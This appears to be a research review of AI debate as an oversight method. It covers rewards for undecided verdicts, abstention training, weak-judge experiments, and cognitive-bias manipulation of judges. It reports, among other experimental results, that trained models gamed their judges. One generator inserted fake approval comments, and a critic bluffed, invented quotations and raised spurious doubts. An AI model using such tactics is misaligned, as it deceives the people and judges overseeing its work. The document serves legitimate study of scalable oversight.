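Guan and Hou's rewards differed from those in the original protocol, where the estimator loses exactly what the prover gains. They trained the estimator to minimise its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the correct answer (0 or 1). They took the correct answers from the larger models. The prover's reward encouraged it to expose poor estimates and to reach correct final answers.

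Neither debater learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score varied widely between iterations. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, although the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations.

One debate from the three-billion-parameter run shows part of the problem. The prover's first subclaim did not properly represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though it had access to the passage. When subclaims are this poorly connected, checking the last one reveals almost nothing about the top-level answer.

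Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that work in theory may not produce good behaviour under ordinary training methods. They think the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale, but the evidence for that is thin because all the models were small and the debates were shallow. They also report in their abstract that the debaters learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimator, but the prover barely changed, so it is unlikely to have learned any such strategy. They describe two comparison methods, direct answering and a conventional debate, but report no results for either.

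The experiment also did not test the protocol's main purpose, because Guan and Hou included no arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw and did not measure obfuscation. They recommend first making the judge's answers reliable, then training the estimator on well-formed subclaims, and only then training both debaters together. They would add tests with hidden flaws last, once the training works on ordinary questions.

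## What reward should an undecided verdict give in training?

Guan and Hou's debaters learned very little, but effective training will teach debaters whatever earns more reward, including how to stop a judge from deciding if that pays off in reward. Designers therefore need to choose the reward for an undecided verdict carefully, even if such verdicts are rare at first. No choice is neutral, because the reward's effect depends on how it compares with what the debater would otherwise get.

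### Five ways to pay for an undecided verdict

In this invented example, the winner of a debate gets +1 and the loser −1. A weak debater wins 20% of the time if it argues clearly, so its expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. It can instead make the debate hard to judge, for instance by using vague terms or an argument too long to check. The judge then reaches no verdict 70% of the time and rules against the debater the other 30%.

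If the weak debater gets x for an undecided verdict, muddying earns 0.7x − 0.3 on average. This is better than −0.6 whenever x is above about −0.43, so an undecided verdict can be worth pursuing even if its reward is negative.

| Signal for an undecided verdict | Weak debater gets | Muddying earns | Better than arguing plainly? | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero to both | 0 | −0.3 | yes | yes |
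| Default win for the weak debater | +1 | +0.4 | yes | yes |
| Default win for the opponent | −1 | −1 | no | yes |
| Judge's probability, at 50% | 0 | −0.3 | yes | yes |
| Judge's probability, at 20% | −0.6 | −0.72 | no | yes |
| Episode discarded | no update, which acts like −0.6 | −0.72 | no | yes, if the two debaters' average rewards are opposite |
| Penalty of 0.1 to both | −0.1 | −0.37 | yes | no |

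Awarding a default win when a verdict is undecided shifts the incentive to create doubt from one debater to the other. If doubt counts against the weak debater, its opponent gains by creating it.

If the reward depends on the judge's probability, a debater given a 75% chance gets 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.5. Muddying the debate then benefits the weak debater if it leaves the judge giving them more than about a 29% chance. A judge who gives each side 50% whenever a debate is confusing therefore rewards confusion, but one who remembers that the weak debater had the poorer case does not.

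### Why zero is not neutral

In *policy-gradient training*, the trainer makes a model's moves more likely if they led to more than the average reward, and less likely if they led to less. The difference between a reward and the average is called the *advantage*. At the start of the example, the weak debater averages −0.6 and its opponent +0.6:

| Outcome for the debater | Advantage for the weak debater | Advantage for the opponent |
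|---|---|---|
| Win | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Undecided, with a reward of zero | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Loss | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Scoring a draw at zero therefore reinforces whatever the weak debater did to get it. As the debater muddies the debate more often, its average reward climbs towards −0.3, but a draw still scores above that average. The opponent learns to keep the debate clear, which is a point in favour of zero, but it can do this only if it is able to clear up the confusion, and it can't when the argument is obfuscated.

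The effect is the same on average whether or not the average reward is subtracted. Without the subtraction, a draw scored at zero changes nothing directly, but losses discourage plain arguing more than they discourage muddying.

A discarded episode, by contrast, has no effect on training, whatever the debater's average reward. In the example, the trainer still counts the 30% of muddied debates that end in a loss, each with an advantage of −0.4. Muddying therefore has an average advantage of 0.3 × −0.4 = −0.12, while arguing plainly has an average of zero, so training mildly discourages muddying. This result depends on subtracting the average reward. If the trainer uses raw rewards, discarding an episode has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero.

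Discarding undecided debates would also let a debater avoid all correction by muddying every debate, and it would remove from training the questions that confuse the judge most.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same arithmetic in a single language model that could answer a question or say that it did not know. The reward was +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training sampled a group of answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. Over training, abstaining became more common in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer.

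In their formula, the sign of the group's average determines whether the update favours abstaining. A group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions averages −0.25, so the update still favours abstaining even though the model can sometimes answer correctly.

### Paying by the judge's votes

In a training experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a version of probability-based rewards. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes how they trained one model as both a generator, which solves a mathematics problem, and a critic, which responds to the solution. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. The generator's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic got the rest, so a vote of six to two in the generator's favour gave them 0.75 and 0.25 respectively.

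These rewards add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change the best strategies, because subtracting one half from each reward gives a zero-sum game. The experiment also penalised wrongly formatted output and critiques that were too long. These penalties lowered one player's reward without raising the other's, so the total rewards were not exactly constant-sum.

Debate training reached peak accuracy of 74.7% on held-out problems, compared with 72.6% for training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the known answers. It also kept the judge's verdicts in line with the truth for much longer. But this depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. That is worse than muddying, because the judge reached verdicts that were often wrong.

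A share of votes also differs from a probability. If a judge favours the generator only slightly but does so every time, the generator gets all eight votes. An undecided judge may split its votes four to four, which amounts to giving both sides a reward of zero.

The critic also gets almost no reward for confirming that a solution is right. It gets close to 0 if the judge accepts the solution, but would get 0.5 for splitting the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues tried a prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they did not reward it for doing so.

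### Ties in preference models

Because human time is limited, Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. If people sometimes call a debate a tie, that model needs a way to learn from ties.

The usual starting point is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each answer a positive strength. If the strengths are a and b, the first answer wins with probability a/(a + b). The model doesn't allow ties, but trainers can drop them from the data or count each as half a win for both sides. In 1970 the statistician Roger Davidson published an extension that adds a tie as a third outcome. The probabilities that the first answer wins, the second wins and they tie are in the ratio a : b : ν√(ab), where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, two equally strong answers tie a third of the time. If one is four times as strong as the other,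 they tie two times in seven.

Davidson's model and the half-win method both treat a tie as evidence that the answers are about equally good. This is reasonable when comparing two holiday destinations but wrong for the debate about the factors of RSA-2048, where one answer is true and the judge cannot tell which. A model trained on such ties would learn to score the true and the false answer alike. Dropping the ties avoids this, but the model then gets no training on the debates that confused people and may give confident verdicts on similar ones.

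### Penalising both debaters

Penalizing both sides for an undecided verdict gives them a shared interest in clarity only if the penalty is large enough. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 leaves the weak debater better off muddying the debate, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.43 to change that. A debater who is certain to lose would prefer any penalty smaller than 1 to losing.

Large penalties for undecided verdicts can deter honest objections. In a passage quoted in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Vojtech Kovarik describes a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Kovarik argues that the debater will mention the flaw if confusion means a draw, but not if it means both sides lose.

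Whether this holds depends on how likely the debater was to win anyway. Suppose the chance was 60%, and rises to 65% whenever the judge is not confused:

| What the debater does | Expected reward if a draw pays 0 | Expected reward if both lose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps quiet | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Points out the flaw | 0.27 | 0.17 |

With these numbers, a penalty below 0.7 would not stop the debater from pointing out the flaw, and one above 0.43 would deter the weak debater in the earlier example, so a penalty of 0.5 would work in both cases. But this is luck, because a designer does not know the probabilities in advance and they differ from debate to debate. A debater whose chance of winning was below 45% would point out the flaw even if both sides stood to lose 1.

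Kovarik worries more generally that under any rewards that aren't zero-sum, debaters can affect their combined reward, and may keep it high by not pointing out flaws in each other's arguments.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* nevertheless proposes a non-zero-sum game. The judge scores each turn separately, giving a debater +1 for a reply that seems decisive against the previous argument and taking 2 points from the other debater. A debater who concedes loses nothing further. If the loss were only 1, a beaten debater would always expect to gain by trying a dishonest reply, because the debate might end before the opponent could answer. With a loss of 2, the debater can expect to gain only if the opponent's chance of answering successfully is below one half.

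The same loss can stop an honest debater from speaking when they expect a misleading but convincing answer. The essay's author later conceded that it gives little reason to prefer this scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find a convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest from dishonest play anyway.

### Scoring probabilities instead of wins

Debaters should be able to express legitimate doubt, but Barnes and Christiano found that rewarding wins penalizes them for it. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

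Their solution is a *proper scoring rule*, a reward that a debater maximises, on average, by stating the probability it believes. The logarithmic rule gives a score equal to the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to the actual outcome, measured in nats. Each debater's reward can be its own score minus the other's, which keeps the game zero-sum.

| Outcome | Chance | Honest score, ln | Dishonest score, ln | Dishonest lead |
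|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 98% | ln 0.98 = −0.0202 | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | +0.0201 |
| The claim is false | 2% | ln 0.02 = −3.912 | ln 0.0001 = −9.210 | −5.298 |

The dishonest debater wins 98% of debates, but its expected lead is 0.98 × 0.0201 − 0.02 × 5.298, or about −0.086 nats.

This can be slow to show up in training because the penalty comes in rare, large losses. In a batch of 50 independent debates, there is a 36% chance that every such claim is true, in which case the dishonest debater comes out ahead in all 50. It would take about 300 debates for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

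A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score against, and an undecided debate doesn't provide one. The designers could use the judge's final probability instead, but then debaters are rewarded for predicting the judge. If a confused judge ends at 50%, a better-informed debater who said 98% gets an average of −1.97 nats, while a debater who said 50% gets −0.69.

### Paying to continue

A debater who muddles the issue to get an undecided verdict gains less if the opponent can prolong the debate until the matter is clear, so the rule for ending a debate affects the rewards. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, a debate continues until one debater resigns because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. Resigning means losing, so a debater who can hope for a draw has no reason to resign.

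*Writeup* describes debate rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues tested in 2019. The rules set a fixed limit on the number of rounds. When a debate reached the limit, the judge had to choose between a claim as it stood and the claim with an objection added. The judge could assume that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful. If a debater could not show a flaw in an argument, the team treated the argument as correct, so an undecided verdict was not possible.

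Later, the team had to deal with dishonest debaters who kept returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could understand. Barnes and Christiano responded with *recursion payments*. At the end of each round, both debaters state whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to continue:

- If neither is willing, the debate ends.
- If one is willing, that debater pays and chooses which claim to discuss next.
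- If both are willing, the rules select one of them at random.

Suppose the fee for another round is 0.05, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. A debater who repeats a question ten times loses 0.5, so stalling soon stops being worthwhile. An honest debater should request another round if it would raise its chance of winning by more than 2.5 percentage points, since each point adds 0.02 to its expected reward. When a debate ends, the judge learns that neither side expected further argument to be worth the fee. If nobody receives the fee, the game is no longer zero-sum, but the designers can make it zero-sum again by giving the fee to the opponent.

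Recursion payments do not settle obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,024 statements and one is false. Halving it down to a single statement takes ten rounds and 0.5 in fees, with only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arriving at the false one. The honest debater should therefore stop at once, which leaves the claim undecided. The designers still need one of the five signals for that verdict.

### Rewarding a model for saying "I don't know"

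A language model that answers questions alone presents a simpler version of the problem. Ordinary scoring gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess is never worse than "I don't know". To change this, a designer can subtract a penalty L for a wrong answer and give 0 for abstaining. A model that is right with probability c then expects c − L(1 − c) from answering, which is positive only if

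**c > L / (1 + L).**

This is the earlier error-cost formula, with a cost of L for a wrong answer and 1 for failing to give a right one. To make "I don't know" the best response below a confidence of t, the designer sets L to t/(1 − t). The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

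Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a designer can get the same behaviour without penalties by giving a reward of t for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They also recommend telling the model the scoring rule. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard that made a model abstain if two of its answers disagreed. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered accuracy. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

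Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found a similar problem in 11 models after warning them of penalties of up to 100. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of the answers wrong.

Putting the penalty into the training reward worked better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with several penalties:

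| Penalty for a wrong answer | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

With the first increase in the penalty, the model gives up only about one correct answer per hundred questions and avoids five wrong ones. When the penalty rises from 1 to 10, it gives up about 25 more correct answers per hundred and avoids 3.5 more wrong ones. This second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about seven times as bad as a correct answer is good.

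Too large a penalty can stop a model from answering at all. In a separate experiment with logic puzzles, a smaller model abstained on every puzzle when the penalty was 20. When the penalty was 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, but on only 10% of them by step 300.

Wei and colleagues compared their three-valued reward with a two-valued one that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions, as a rule that counts doubt against the speaker would. On one set of questions, with retrieved documents available, the two-valued reward produced 60.3% correct answers, 39.5% wrong ones and almost no abstentions. The three-valued reward produced 56.6% correct answers and 19.4% wrong ones, halving the errors but lowering accuracy by about four points.

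Other work has adjusted the size of the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) varied the reward according to how consistent the model's sampled answers were. This beat a fixed three-valued reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

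### When the opponent causes the doubt

These results do not apply directly to debate. A model answering alone cannot make a question harder, and its trainer has the correct answers, so "I don't know" usually reflects a gap in the model's knowledge or ability. In a debate, the judge abstains, and either debater can cause the abstention. If the weak debater in the earlier example starts muddying the debate, and an undecided verdict earns zero reward, its opponent's expected reward falls from +0.6 to +0.3 even if the opponent argues as before.

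A higher confidence threshold makes it easier for the weak debater to stall the judge. Suppose a judge would be 95% sure of the right answer after a plain debate. If the judge gives a verdict whenever one side is more likely to be right, the weak debater has to lower that confidence by 45 percentage points to avoid losing. If the judge has to be more than 90% sure, 5 points is enough. So the penalty that makes a lone model suitably careful can make a judge easy to stall.

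Wei and colleagues describe groups in which a lone model produces only wrong answers and abstentions. Reinforcing the abstentions is right in that case, because the model cannot answer the question. But a debater may get only losses and draws because its answer is false. If draws earn zero reward, the same calculation reinforces the moves that kept the judge from discovering that the answer was false.

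Sampling each debater's answers before the debate, as Pan and colleagues do with a single model, might help separate the two kinds of doubt. If the debaters consistently gave the same answer beforehand and the judge still could not decide, the debate itself probably created the doubt. But this would not show which debater was responsible, and a model that benefits from draws could learn to give inconsistent answers beforehand.

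## What do experiments show about judges who must decide or may leave a debate open?

Most experiments with AI debaters don't let the judge return an undecided verdict, so debaters can't benefit from one. The judge has to call an answer right or wrong, or name one side as the winner. When the judge is unsure, the verdict depends on the judge's own tendencies, which work like a burden of proof that nobody set deliberately.

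### Calling an answer right or wrong

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. A proposer answered a question, and a critic said whether it agreed with the answer. After two rounds of speeches from both, the judge labelled the answer correct or incorrect. In the comparison format, called *consultancy*, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

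The tasks had checkable answers. There were 976 programming-contest problems, where a correct program passes a set of hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver works out a rule from example grids and must produce the final grid exactly. The study used five pairs of models:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change with a critic, in macro-F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
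| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, and the last two results are indistinguishable from zero.

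*Macro-F1* is the average of two scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with the share of answers deserving that verdict that receive it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) chose this measure in *When does debate help a weak judge?* because a judge that always gives the same verdict can still score well on plain accuracy. In their Opus pairing, a judge that accepted every answer would be 60.8% accurate but would have a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because its score for "incorrect" would be zero.

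A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly, so debate might look better merely because it makes judges say "incorrect" more often. In the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge accepted 86.4% of answers after consultancy and 79.0% after debate. But Elasky and colleagues calculated that random verdicts at those rates would differ by only about one point of macro-F1, far less than the 14 points they observed. Plain accuracy was also higher after debate, by 7.6 percentage points in that pairing and by about 11 in each of the puzzle pairings.

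Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues report that endorsements of wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the three successful pairings, while rejections of correct answers hardly changed. These figures seem to be shares of all verdicts, so they understate the effect on wrong answers. In the stronger Qwen pairing, 26.3% of the answers were wrong. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points, and the average of the judge's success rates on correct and wrong answers rose by 14.3 points. Together, these gains imply that the judge rejected about 28 more of every 100 wrong answers, or about 7.5 of every 100 verdicts. The same calculation gives about 27 more of every 100 wrong answers for the Gemini pairing and 23 for Opus.

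Elasky and colleagues found two possible reasons why the critic made no difference in the other two pairings. The critics were no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking themselves when they had a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. In the remaining cases with a critic, it mostly summarised what the critic had said. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

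Even the successful judges may have relied heavily on the critic. The judge in the stronger Qwen pairing had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on hard questions, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often "just rubber stamping". This seems at odds with their finding that the same judge did its own checking in 98% of the correct verdicts they reviewed after debates. Both could be true if the judge checks the critic's claim but rarely finds the mistake in it.

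### The judge's lean as a burden of proof

A judge who is unsure but has to answer will lean one way. The table shows what happened to each judge's verdicts when the researchers added the critic's opening opinion to the bare answer, with no further speeches:

| Judge | Change in correct answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 points | −35.0 points |
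| Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.5 made opposite errors when they judged the same set of puzzles without a critic. Gemini accepted too many wrong answers, as if an objector had to prove the mistake. Opus rejected too many correct ones, as if the proposer had to prove the answer. The critic therefore helped mainly by giving Gemini reasons to reject answers and Opus reasons to accept them.

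If a debate leaves the question open, a judge with Gemini's lean would tend to rule for the proposer, and one with Opus's lean would tend to rule against. Replacing one judge with the other would therefore shift the burden of proof to the other side, even if the rules stayed the same.

For the code problems, the judge's instructions did state a burden. The judge had to find a concrete input on which the program failed before calling it wrong, and had to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. It also had to work through an example and treat the proposer's defence as biased. Even so, the judge sometimes rejected programs that both debaters considered correct, because it invented failing inputs, often through arithmetic mistakes. As Linna and Linna point out about courts, a rule about doubt has no effect when the judge doesn't notice the doubt.

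Elasky and colleagues then removed all four clauses. Macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.774 after consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.847 after debate, so the gain from having a critic shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. They consider the smaller figure more reliable. Because they removed the clauses together, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the instruction about doubt.

The same change made gpt-oss-20B worse in every format. One reason may be that the judge wrote more verdicts that the scoring program couldn't read. The program could read more than 99% of its debate verdicts before the change, but only 87% afterwards. Elasky and colleagues think this accounts for part of the lower score, which implies that some unreadable verdicts counted as mistakes. An unreadable verdict is an unplanned third outcome, and a designer needs a rule for it just as for a deliberate "undecided".

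### Which wrong verdict does more harm in training?

Elasky and colleagues consider it worse to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. The first error teaches a model that flawed reasoning earns a reward, while the second only withholds a reward the model deserved.

On average, though, rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones weaken training equally. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0. If the judge accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, a correct answer earns *s* − *f* more than a wrong one on average. If *s* is 90% and *f* is 40%, the difference is 0.5. Lowering *f* or raising *s* by ten points increases it to 0.6. Withholding a reward from a correct answer also does harm, because training discourages answers that earn less than the average.

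The better argument for treating the errors differently is that *s* and *f* change as the models learn. A proposer can search for wrong answers that the judge accepts and produce more of them, so *f* tends to grow. The proposer has no reason to look for correct answers that the judge rejects, but a critic rewarded for every rejection does, so training in a zero-sum debate can increase both errors.

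### People who have to name a culprit

People who must give a verdict can also be manipulated. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each debate had six turns, in which the sides set the scene, made their arguments and replied.

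The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and replies to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The four techniques were anchoring the reader on an early piece of information, writing at greater length, using logical fallacies, and using professional-sounding jargon. They applied each technique separately to the true side and the false side, in two versions. With one unaltered debate per story, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and had to choose a suspect, earning a $0.50 bonus if they were right.

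Rewriting a side's speeches moved the verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues had screened the rewritten debates beforehand, keeping only those that swayed at least one of six language-model judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6-point average therefore applies to manipulation selected for its effect, not to wordy or jargon-filled speeches in general.

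The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was close to 52%, barely better than chance. One cause is that the researchers had chosen the innocent suspect who looked guiltiest to earlier readers. So the debate probably left the question open for many judges, and something other than the evidence determined their choice.

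Speaking order may be one such influence, but the design can't isolate its effect. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The 63% and 41% figures therefore come from different stories, and one pair may have been easier.

Noticing the manipulation seemed to help participants resist it. Of the 88 people who identified the rewritten side, 48% voted for it, compared with 63% of the others. Participants also rated their confidence on a seven-point scale, but the main analysis counted hesitant and firm choices equally, as would any reward based only on the winner.

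### Training against a judge's votes

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, whereas the models in the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier discovered tricks through training. Each of the judge's eight votes had to name either Alice, who solved the mathematics problem, or Bob, the critic.

When Kenton and colleagues trained the model Alice without the critic, Bob, it learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or Bob, saying the solution was sound. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Training with a critic prevented this behaviour, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

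Bob also changed during training. He often conceded early on that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. One of his late tactics was to quibble about the wording of a problem, for example by asking whether its numbers had to be real. This seldom won him a majority, but it sometimes won him a few votes, and each vote added to his reward. When the reward depends on the number of votes, a critic gains by raising small doubts, even though no verdict is ever "undecided".

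Bob behaved this way with either of two prompts. One told him to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. The other told him that if he found no mistake, he should point the judge to the part of the solution that most needed checking. Pointing this out would be useful when an argument might be obfuscated, but the reward depended on votes, and training overrode both prompts.

The rules also placed part of the burden of proof on Alice by requiring the judge to count her solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem she hadn't proved. In a summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues call the protocol conservative because Alice must present an overwhelmingly convincing solution. They accept that Bob may argue against correct solutions, or even lie, because they intend to keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. But they were less comfortable with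 his use of bold type and capital letters and his talk of catastrophic flaws.

The bluffing got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Bob then invented quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to the level reached with the normal judge. In early tests with the normal judge, a reply had made no difference.

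They also had the judge choose between two solutions instead of assessing one. The chosen solution earned 1 and the other 0. This led to faster exploitation of the judge than training on single solutions did. When both solutions are right, or both wrong, the judge can't choose between them on correctness, but one still earns 1, so training rewards whatever else decided the choice.

If a player's reasoning section was missing or invalid, its whole reward became −1. A solution without a clearly marked final answer also received a negative reward. Kenton and colleagues don't say how they handled a vote that named neither player.

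They also discuss another 2026 experiment, which used reinforcement learning to train debaters on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections that increasingly misled the judge. They think the debating model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems, which led the other team to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens, a few hundred words. Training does not always change behaviour that much, since Guan and Hou's debaters hardly improved.

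### Choosing the best of many answers

A proposer can improve while its judge gets worse. The research group Arcadia Alignment explains that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. For instance, a judge might reject most correct answers and still prefer them to wrong ones.

The group studied debate using *best-of-n* selection, without training any models. In this method, a model writes many answers and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. Choosing from more answers selects more strongly for whatever the judge rewards, so the method gives a preview of what training might encourage while using less compute than training would. The tests covered 28 questions on programming, formal proofs, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. In the main tests, the debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the judge was a smaller Qwen model.

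The judge never had to commit to a verdict. Arcadia Alignment read off the probabilities it assigned to the words "yes" and "no" and used

**P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))**

as the proposer's chance of winning. A judge divided equally between the two words gives a score of 0.5, and that doubt passes into the reward unchanged. The formula does ignore any other answer the judge might prefer. A judge with 30% on "yes", 10% on "no" and 60% on something like "unclear" would get a score of 0.75.

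The researchers made this choice partly to avoid ties. If the judge voted five times on each answer, many answers might get all five votes, and the method could not rank those answers against each other. In a check on the programming questions, the researchers let the judge reason before answering and used eight votes instead. The conclusions about critics stayed the same.

Without a critic, choosing among more programming answers raised the judge's scores but lowered the share of correct answers. Adding a critic removed this effect. A reply from the proposer improved accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs. Using the strongest of many critiques instead of an ordinary one made no clear difference, although the method could have missed a small benefit.

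The instructions forbade the critic to concede, so it had to claim a mistake even if it found none. One programming question shows how a judge treats such claims. A walker starts at the centre of a star with N arms of M points each and moves to a random neighbouring point at every step. The task is to compute the average number of steps needed to visit every point. The proposed answer used the formula N × M × (N × M + N − 1).

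The proposer's chance of winning stayed at 0.59 after a critique that called the formula almost certainly wrong but gave no case where it failed. The chance dropped to zero after another critique gave a specific case, claiming that for two arms with one point each, the average should be 4 but the formula gives 6.

The average is actually 5. The walker reaches one of the points in a single step. Each two-step trip back through the centre then has a one in two chance of reaching the other point, so it takes two trips on average, or four more steps. The formula does fail, as the critique claimed, but the critique's calculation was wrong. Arcadia Alignment presents the critique as a successful counterexample, which it is, but the judge went from doubt to certainty because of a false number. A critic could presumably turn a judge against a correct answer with an equally specific mistake.

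### When the judge may leave a debate open

Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws in debates. In preliminary runs, this did no better than training without a critic, and in some cases may have done worse. They don't give the reward for a draw or say how often draws occurred. They report these runs together with runs in which the critic didn't learn, and conclude that training both players is essential. That could explain why the fixed critics failed, but not why allowing draws didn't help. The critic might have learned to aim for draws, or the judge might have used them to avoid hard decisions, and these problems would need different remedies.

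Elasky and colleagues described a rule that they planned to test but had not yet used in training. It treats agreement between the debaters as a separate outcome. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if the shared answer is wrong, and otherwise neither gains or loses anything.

Suppose every gain and loss is 1, and the critic thinks the judge will find the answer wrong with probability *q*. On average, disagreeing earns *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, and agreeing earns −*q*. The critic should therefore disagree whenever *q* is above one third. Without the penalty for a shared mistake, the threshold would be one half. The penalty thus makes critics object to answers that are probably right but still doubtful. When *q* is below one third, critics do better to agree, because agreeing with an answer the judge finds right earns zero, while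 a failed objection loses 1.

The drawback is that the proposer earns nothing for a correct answer that convinces the critic, but earns 1 for a correct answer that provokes a failed objection. Training might then favour correct answers that look suspicious, which is the opposite of what a judge needs.

The two systems of Han, Xiong and Ma, described earlier, let the arguments end in balance but break the tie before giving a final answer. One uses its cut-off score, and the other leaves the choice to a language model. In the second system, the model's tendency to favor one side decides the case, so the burden of proof again depends on which model the designers happened to choose.
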